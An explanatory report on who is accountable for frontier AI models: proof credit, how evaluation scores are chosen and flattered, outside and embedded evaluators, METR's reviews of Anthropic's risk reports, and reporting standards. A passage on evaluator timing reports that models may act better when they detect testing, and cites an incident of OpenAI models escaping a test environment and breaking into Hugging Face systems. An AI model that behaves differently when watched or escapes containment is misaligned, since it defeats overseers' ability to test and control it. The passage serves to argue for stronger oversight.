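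Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes measuring the human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be choosing the problem, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics. This rule would stop people from taking credit for a model's work. But the same proof would earn less credit each time the tools improved, which seems unfair to someone who spent a year on it.

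Disclosure is easier to agree on. Guo wants authors to report what the tools did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, rather than advertise a product. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and starts his essay with one. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples, check facts, search for legal precedents, help with the bibliography and remind him of words he had forgotten, and he did all the writing himself. His statement is two sentences long, and an AI company could describe how it produced a model's data pipeline at similar length.

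### The Yang–Mills proof

In autumn 2026 OpenAI brought a committee of five physicists a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the forces inside atoms, exists as a mathematical object. The committee, chaired by David Gross, had not expected or asked for the proof and decided to check it before releasing it. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reports that mathematicians waited weeks before the committee put it online on November 10.

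The proof was in Lean, so a computer could confirm that each step followed from the one before. The committee concentrated on whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced. In their November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.

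The committee had a different complaint, that the earlier work on which the proof rests "is not properly credited". It did not say in that statement whose work was missing. Its members thought both problems showed that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period, then release it with an explanation of what it establishes. But they thought physicists should debate this policy before anyone applied it. They released the rest of OpenAI's material the same day, marked as unassessed.

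The proof was correct, but its credits were wrong. Lean can check 17 million lines of reasoning, but experts in the field still have to check whether the author has cited the people whose ideas made that reasoning possible. Under the Leiden Declaration, a human author would have had to check the citations before publication and answer for any omissions. When a paper names only a company as its author, readers can't tell whether anyone had that responsibility.

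Credit is even harder to establish if the missing source was never published. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had developed related work partly with Codex. They say this work may have influenced OpenAI's model without attribution.

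Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor, which is relevant but doesn't make the complaint wrong. Outsiders can't settle the complaint by reading the two proofs, because similar ideas could also come from the same published papers. They would need to know whether anything from those Codex sessions reached the model, in training or later. OpenAI could check its own records, but outside mathematicians can't search them the way anyone can search OLMo's training data.

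## Who ran the evaluations, and who checked them?

The scores in a model report are harder to check than a formal proof, which a computer can check no matter who wrote it. The scores depend on choices that the company made beforehand and often doesn't describe. Most companies also test their own models, so the people making these choices usually want the model to do well.

### From a test to a published score

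A score typically comes about like this:

1. Staff choose the tests or write new ones.
2. They choose a version of the model. A company saves many versions during training and may tune several for different purposes.
3. They decide how to run the test, including the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts and how long the model may reason.
4. They search the training data for leaked test questions.
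5. They run the test and grade the answers.
6. They decide which scores to publish, and which rivals' scores to print next to them.

A company can have an interest in a test before anyone runs it. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this support only in December, in the acknowledgments of a revised paper, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that it did. Still, readers needed to know about OpenAI's support from the start.

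The same score also shows how much the model version and test settings can matter. The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and OpenAI staff said they had tuned the public version for everyday use. Both scores could be correct, but customers could use only the version that scored about 10%.

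Prompting can even reverse a ranking. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Google's first Gemini report gives Gemini Ultra 90.0% and GPT-4 87.3% when each model answered every question 32 times and a rule picked the final answer. With five worked examples and a single answer, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. Google printed both comparisons but advertised the 90.0% score.

Readers can rarely attribute any of these decisions to a person. Even with GPT-4's contributor list, which is about the best case, they can attribute only some of them.

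| Decision | How it can flatter a model | Whom GPT-4's list identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Leaving out tests that the model does badly on | People who ran tests, but not who chose them |
| Model version | Testing a version that customers never get | Nobody |
| Prompting | Giving the model more attempts or help than its rivals | Nobody specifically |
| Leaked test data | Not looking, or not looking hard | Eight people |
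| Selective reporting | Publishing only the best results | 29 people who worked on the text, but not who chose the results |

For most later models, a reader can attribute all five only to the company. The main exception is a test that an outside body ran and put its name to.

### What companies disclosed about their tests

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) found that companies across the industry published plenty of test results but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Only some of the 13 companies let outside evaluators test their models before release.

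None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the tests, not even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100. This doesn't show that any of them cheated, since a company may have searched for leaked questions and kept the results to itself. Overlap is also hard to measure, because a search for exact copies misses translated or reworded questions. But a company could still describe its search and what it found, as OpenAI partly did for GPT-4.

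The index's researchers had a conflict of interest of their own when Kevin Klyman, one of the study's leaders, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to a footnote, the team had already finalised the scores, he took no further part, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. The footnote is three sentences long, and a company could write a similar one about employees who test a model they helped to build.

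### The Llama 4 episode

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. In the announcement, Meta reported that Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick second, behind a Google model.

The version on LMArena differed from the one people could download. Meta called it an "experimental chat version" and said in small print under a chart that it had optimised the model for conversation. Users soon noticed that it wrote longer, chattier answers with many emojis.

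LMArena responded within days. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could judge the answers themselves, changed its rules, and added the downloadable version, which TechCrunch found in 32nd place. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

Nobody disputes these facts. Meta had disclosed the difference, but where most readers would miss it, and it used the score to promote a model that hadn't received that score.

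A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post in Chinese on the forum 1Point3Acres. The writer claimed to have worked on Llama 4 and alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the later stages of training so the model would reach its targets. The writer also claimed to have resigned and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied on April 7 that the company had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to early problems with running the model. Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the post or produced evidence for the accusation.

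Under the ICMJE rules, authors must approve the final paper, so a scientist who objects to it can refuse to sign. But on a company's list of several hundred names, nobody would notice one missing name, and readers couldn't tell a protest from a clerical error. Readers couldn't check the request about the name against an author list, because Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report like the one for Llama 3.

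Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026, shortly after leaving the company, that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores, and that Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved.

LeCun's account suggests that Meta chose model versions to suit other tests as well as LMArena. He didn't say that Meta trained on test questions, so his account doesn't support that accusation. He was senior enough to know what had happened, but a different division had built Llama 4, and he had left to start his own company after disagreeing with Meta about the direction of AI research. His remarks are good evidence that people inside Meta thought the results were misleading, but weaker evidence of exactly what the team did.

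There is also evidence of selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. LMArena allowed this, and disputed other parts of the paper. But testing many versions and publishing the best score inflates the result even without any cheating. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

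Meta hasn't publicly said who chose the version for LMArena. If LeCun is right, people at Meta faced consequences, but outsiders can't tell whether those people made the decision.

### Testers thanked by name

Outside testers can catch some of these problems if they get enough access and can publish what they find. Journal reviewers have occasionally acted as outside testers, as they did for DeepSeek's R1, but most outside testing happens under an agreement with the developer.

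OpenAI named 41 of its outside red-teamers in the acknowledgments for GPT-4. It chose them, gave them early versions of the model and decided which of their findings to publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2023 that most of those it interviewed had earned about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours of work. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries.

Other companies have mostly credited organisations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 names Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive people, along with government institutes. Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions "external groups" without identifying them, though Google named several outside testers when it released Gemini 3. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was also crediting mainly organisations.

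When companies name organisations instead of individual testers, the testers lose public credit, which can matter to those who want more such work. For accountability, though, an organisation's name is probably more useful. When OpenAI recruited for its red-teaming network in 2023, it warned applicants that confidentiality agreements would often cover the work, so a reader might track down one of the 41 people and learn nothing. An organisation can negotiate the right to publish before it starts, and refuse the job if the company doesn't agree.

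### Contracted testers and government institutes

In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the outside testers for o3: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs. METR is an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. The testers received early versions and the final release candidates. OpenAI describes this kind of testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods.

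A tester that doesn't depend on a developer's money can still need its permission to publish. METR is funded by donations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, and said that this was not true of its other reports. Readers of the GPT-5 report knew about this requirement only because METR disclosed it.

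Timing is a further weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then, a company's own staff may have been using the model for months. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo's main example is an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Tests of the final version could not have caught this because it happened much earlier in development.

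The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government institutes funded by the public rather than by developers, and they choose their own tests. In 2024 the American body (then called the AI Safety Institute) signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before release. Neither side published the full terms, so a reader can't tell what a company may remove from a report.

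An institute doesn't need the developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek had no chance to delay or edit it. But governments have interests too. The US commerce secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates", which is a good reason to have someone else evaluate the models as well.

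### Evaluators inside the company

In early 2026, METR tried a broader review with four developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

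The Hugging Face break-in then led the companies to promise outside evaluators more access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that on September 12 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI, and the right to publish their findings. Dario Amodei had made a similar commitment for Anthropic.

More than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods and access. They also said an AI company should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on the findings.

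On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied the six people with equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

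One of those other evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture. Constantin reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture uses Claude Code more than any other Anthropic customer. The arrangement doesn't seem to meet the open letter's condition on other business. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet.

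Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially independent of it. Accenture as a whole probably is, since $200 million a year is a tiny share of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But the people who do the evaluations work for a much smaller unit, and they may well worry about losing their largest client.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings.

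Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff get six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and had to approve the people Transluce sent. Transluce can ask for more access and will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined.

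OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because Apollo sees some of the worst risks in internal use, which outsiders can't examine unless they work inside OpenAI. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see it, but the public won't.

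Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people spent four months at OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

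Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find other evidence, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing a rumour as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a lot of control over the kind of information companies most want to keep quiet.

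Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Several safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter anyone who wanted to report a problem privately. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships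 over time.

| Form | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who can delay or redact the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual red-teamers | The company | The company | Early versions of the model | The company usually writes the only public account |
| Contracted testers | The company | The company, or the tester's donors | Versions of the model before release | The company, to an extent that varies by contract |
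| Government institutes | The government, with the company's consent for unreleased models | Taxpayers | Unreleased models by agreement, downloadable ones freely | Mostly undisclosed, but nobody at the company for downloadable models |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free use of models from Anthropic | Employee-like | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Anthropic, with more say than over METR |
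| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce is unpaid, and OpenAI covers its computing costs | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

In every row except the one for government institutes, the company chooses its own evaluator. It could drop an evaluator that embarrassed it, so the best evidence of an evaluator's independence is that it has already published embarrassing findings and still has access.

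### METR's corrections of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done this at least twice. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its current models is acceptable. In its February 2026 report, it used a staff survey as evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to establish much.

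METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its reviews of both the original and the planned changes so that readers could still see what had been wrong.

The second correction concerned a more important number. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works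 at METR but wasn't involved in this review.

METR had also read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

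The public sentence was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it was misleading. A reader would have concluded that the threshold was some way off, while Anthropic privately thought the threshold might already have been passed. Even a careful reader could not have discovered this from the public report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

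METR published its estimate on the same day, after eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate was 1.9 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR therefore showed that the public should have known how close Anthropic was to a factor of two, but not that Anthropic had passed it.

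Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but otherwise they have to trust METR. Its suggested citation for both documents names only the organisation as author.

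The same week, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it told them that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Whether METR's review prompted the change isn't public, but the new statement was much closer to METR's view than the sentence Anthropic had published in August.

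## What should a model report contain, and how much do companies disclose?

Readers of Anthropic's August risk report couldn't tell what the company had kept for the private version. A reporting standard wouldn't have fixed this, but it can help readers notice simpler omissions because they know what a report should contain. Researchers have proposed such standards since 2018. Most cover data and models in great detail but include only a few questions about the people who made them.

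### Datasheets, model cards and checklists

Electronic components come with datasheets that describe how they behave and what they are for. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed a similar document for datasets, in which the creators answer dozens of questions. These include several about people:

- Who created the dataset, and on behalf of which organisation?
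- Who funded it?
- Who collected the data, and what did they earn?
- Who maintains the dataset, and how can readers contact them?

A datasheet doesn't have to identify any individual, because a team's name is enough to answer the question about creators. The question about pay is more unusual because it covers workers who are rarely listed as authors. If the invented prescription paper had included a completed datasheet, readers would know whether anyone paid the six pharmacists.

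Gebru and her colleagues tested drafts of the datasheet with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when they came in a single block, so the researchers spread them throughout the datasheet. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the facts relevant to compliance instead. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard that makes them uncomfortable, which limits how much it can require.

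Information about the people who collected a dataset is also hard to recover later. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) is a datasheet template for machine translation that someone other than the dataset's creator can fill in. It omits the question about who collected the data and what they earned, because creators rarely publish the answer.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the model card, a template with fields for the "person or organization developing model", which can help readers spot conflicts of interest, and for a contact such as an email address. A company can fill in these fields with its own name and a shared mailbox. The Claude 3 and Grok 4 cards, which are unsigned, therefore meet the requirement to identify the developer as fully as they would if they listed a thousand names.

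A later study, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), describes this part of the card as covering "responsible parties" and how to contact them. That is a generous reading of the template, since the people who developed a model aren't necessarily the ones who will be accountable for it.

System cards have no agreed template. OpenAI listed hundreds of people in its card for GPT-4o and nobody in its card for GPT-6 Astra, and no voluntary standard favoured either choice.

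The checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 has a different purpose, which is to make experiments easier to repeat. Joelle Pineau, then at McGill University and Facebook, developed it, and it covers matters such as code, data, hardware and the number of training runs. This suits small experiments, because someone who can repeat the work has less need to question the authors. But very few organisations could afford to repeat the training of a frontier model, even if they had the data and code, so for these models it matters more that somebody can answer questions.

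| Standard | Who made it? | Whom to contact? | Which other people does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A team and its organisation | The owner, curator or manager | Funders, and data collectors with their pay |
| Model card | A person or an organisation | An address for feedback | Nobody else who worked on the model |
| System card | No agreed rule | No agreed rule | Often outside testers, if the company chooses |
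| NeurIPS checklist | No question | No question | Crowd workers, with their instructions and pay |

None of these standards requires a company to disclose who decided to release a model or who takes responsibility for the document's accuracy.

### How the transparency index works

Nobody enforces the voluntary standards, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index at least measures what companies disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each with a definition, scoring notes and a sample answer. Wan and colleagues produced the latest edition, from December 2025, in four steps:

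1. They contacted 23 companies and invited each to submit a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports on six others itself, using public documents.
2. Two team members scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
3. Each company saw its provisional scores and could dispute them or disclose more. This raised the average score by almost ten points, and AI21's by 19.
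4. The team published the final scores along with all the reports.

An AI agent helped search for information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. It ran on Claude 4, which was also one of the models being assessed, but people reviewed everything it found.

The scoring is strict because companies get no partial credit. Google disclosed that it had trained Gemini 2.5 on several "pods" of 8,960 chips each, and named the type of chip. Stanford CRFM gave it no point for hardware because Google hadn't disclosed the total number of chips. Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for disclosing how much computing its final training run used, which only IBM and Writer did.

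### What the totals measure

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In the latest edition, scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that transparency declined in 2025 after improving in 2024.

Some of that decline is real. In 2024 AI21 disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

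But the 17-point drop doesn't measure the decline, because Wan and his colleagues changed the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The team also made some of the old ones harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

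The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. A company can include unpublished facts in its report, whereas the Stanford team can find only what is already public. Companies willing to write a report are probably more open anyway, so the gap doesn't show how much writing a report raised their scores. Anthropic didn't submit a report and still scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which did.

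IBM's score is impressive, but its Granite model cost only about $10 million to build, so IBM probably had fewer secrets to protect than companies with much larger models. The five biggest American developers in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and his colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one.

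Companies disclosed least about how they built their models. They earned 27% of the available points for data, computing and other resources, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use after release. Most of the people this report discusses, from data workers to engineers, worked in this least transparent area.

Even so, a company could earn all 100 points without naming any employees. Some indicators cover data workers' conditions and the organisations that test a model, but none requires a list of contributors.

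Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also covers 13 organisations but focuses on what happens after a model is released. It found that the leading organisations had made significant progress in publishing information on how people use their models. The public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are, and the companies hadn't published research on the risk of worker abuse in their labour supply.

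### The organisation chart test

One of the indicators added in 2025 is closely related to contributor lists. To earn the point, a company must publish an organisation chart for the team that builds and releases its model, with the number or proportion of people in each part of the team.

Google did not provide a chart. It replied that a model like Gemini requires "a broad range of matrixed teams", meaning that employees may answer to more than one manager, and pointed to its "public acknowledgment of contributing organizations". Stanford gave it zero. So did nine other companies' disclosures, or lack of them:

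| Company | Model | Wrote its own report? | Total score | Organisation chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 | 1 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Yes | 72 | 1 |
| AI21 | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Yes | 41 | 0 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Yes | 39 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Yes | 35 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | No | 32 | 0 |
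| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | No | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 | 0 |

Google credited 3,295 people and still failed a test about how it organises its staff. The list of names doesn't show how many people worked on safety and how many on pretraining, or who managed whom. Acknowledging whole departments doesn't help either, because a department could have contributed five people or five hundred.

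GPT-4's list would have come closer, because it divides the work into areas and names most of the leads. But many people appear under several tasks, so adding up the names under each task would overstate the team's size. The list also doesn't show which leads reported to which executives.

A chart can pass without naming anyone. Stanford's sample answer lists only job titles and headcounts, such as a managing director for safety with 24 people and one for pretraining with 12. The sample gives a total of 63 people, but its teams add up to 71, probably by mistake. In a real company, the same discrepancy could mean that eight people each belonged to two teams, which is the sort of complication Google was describing.

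The test is a reasonable way to learn about a company's priorities. If a developer claims that safety comes first, readers would like to know whether a third of its staff work on safety or a fiftieth, and whether that share is rising. Publishing proportions doesn't give recruiters any names, and it reveals little about how a model works. Employees with two managers make the count harder, but Google could have given an estimate and explained how it counted them.

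A chart without names is less useful for accountability. A reader who suspects that test questions leaked into the training data would learn how many people worked on data, but not whom to ask. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) also warns that readers are unlikely to care about long descriptions of a company's internal structure. It suggests disclosing which executive is responsible for each area of risk and who on the board oversees AI.

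In its failed answer, Google explained that "executive reviewers" assess the test results and risks "before making a launch decision". This is a vague description of who decides to release the model, but all of OpenAI's contributor lists left that information out. A company could also omit it and still pass Stanford's test with a good chart. The most useful disclosure would give a head count for each team and the name, or at least the title, of the person who makes its main decisions.

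### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A report also has to come out in time to be useful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google considered the release experimental and would publish a card when it made the model generally available. Anyone with a Google account could already use the model for free.

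On April 16, 22 days after the release, Google published a short card with very little about safety tests. On April 28 it added a longer document with the results of specific evaluations. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a promise it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other AI companies had agreed there to publish information about their risk assessments and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in them. The lawmakers urged Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for its safety reports, and to disclose who had tested each model.

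Google told *TIME* that it was keeping its commitments. It also named its outside testers, which included Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the institute received the model only after its release, so its tests could not have informed the decision to launch.

Google had a partial defense, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for safety reports and didn't define "experimental". Still, the lawmakers' complaint was fair. People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and those who wanted to judge its safety needed the results while deciding whether to use it.

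A company earns a point on the transparency index if it tests its model's risks before release and publishes the results when the model comes out. Only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned this point.

The lawmakers' letter got some answers even though no one knew which Google employees had delayed the model card, because the lawmakers could question the company publicly and a journalist followed up. But if the lawmakers disliked the explanation, they could punish Google only by damaging its reputation.

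### DeepSeek's journal review

A scientific journal has more power than people who write an open letter, because it can refuse to publish a paper until it gets satisfactory answers. DeepSeek accepted this condition when it submitted its paper on R1, a reasoning model, to *Nature* in February 2025. Eight reviewers examined the paper, and *Nature* published it that September along with their comments and DeepSeek's replies.

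The review improved the paper in several ways:

- Reviewers worried that R1 might have seen test questions in training. DeepSeek explained how it had searched for them and added results on tests that had come out after the model's release.
- Reviewers wanted more information about safety, including how easily someone could build a harmful model from R1. DeepSeek added a section on its safety tests and compared R1 with rival models.
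- DeepSeek described its data and methods more clearly, and toned down passages that made the model sound human.

DeepSeek gave an unusually detailed answer about test questions leaking into its training data. It had removed any training text that shared a run of ten words or word fragments with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledged that this search would miss reworded questions, so R1 may still have been trained on versions of older tests.

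A reader can judge this explanation without knowing who ran the search. It serves readers better than most contributor lists would, and they have it because the reviewers knew what to ask and had the power to insist on an answer. The paper also names Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, as its corresponding author.

In the published version, DeepSeek also estimated that turning its V3 model into R1 had taken about $294,000 of computing, on top of roughly $6 million for V3. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments, so they are much lower than the full cost of developing the model.

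DeepSeek still did not publish the full training data or the code that others would need to train R1 themselves. In the transparency index three months later, R1 earned two of the 12 points for disclosure of how DeepSeek acquired its data and, like every other model, none for disclosure of the overlap between training data and tests. Journal reviewers can decide that a paper supports its conclusions without demanding everything a transparency researcher would want.

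The review also came too late to affect whether DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had released the model in January, before it submitted the paper, and *Nature* accepted the paper in July, after people had downloaded the model millions of times. The reviewers could still make DeepSeek correct its account of R1. A company that updates its models every few months may not want to wait half a year for reviewers, though it could submit the paper after the release, as DeepSeek did.

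### Who will use the information?

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, September 2026) argues that companies should first work out who will read a report and what those people have to decide. A researcher can use detailed test scores, for example, but an investor may learn more from knowing who is responsible for managing risk. Allison-Hope and Wallace don't expect one document to satisfy everybody.

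Sam Wallace and Dunstan Allison-Hope both disclose an interest in this approach. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the organisation. Partnership on AI's draft recommendations follow the same reasoning. They are meant to help companies cover AI in their financial and sustainability reports, using existing reporting standards.

Companies should publish material information and leave out the rest, because unnecessary detail makes the important parts harder to find. Partnership on AI considers information material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. The word "obscuring" is useful because it also covers disclosures like Meta's small print about the version of Llama 4 on LMArena.

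By this standard, a list of 3,295 names without roles does badly. The people on it get some credit, but it is hard to think of a decision that the list would help a reader make. Other readers need quite different information about people:

- A researcher with a question about leaked test data needs to know who led the data work, or how the company searched for leaks.
- A future employer wants to know what a particular engineer did.
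- An investor wants to know which executive is responsible for a risk, and whether that person's pay depends on managing it well.
- A labour group needs the names of the vendors and the wages they pay.

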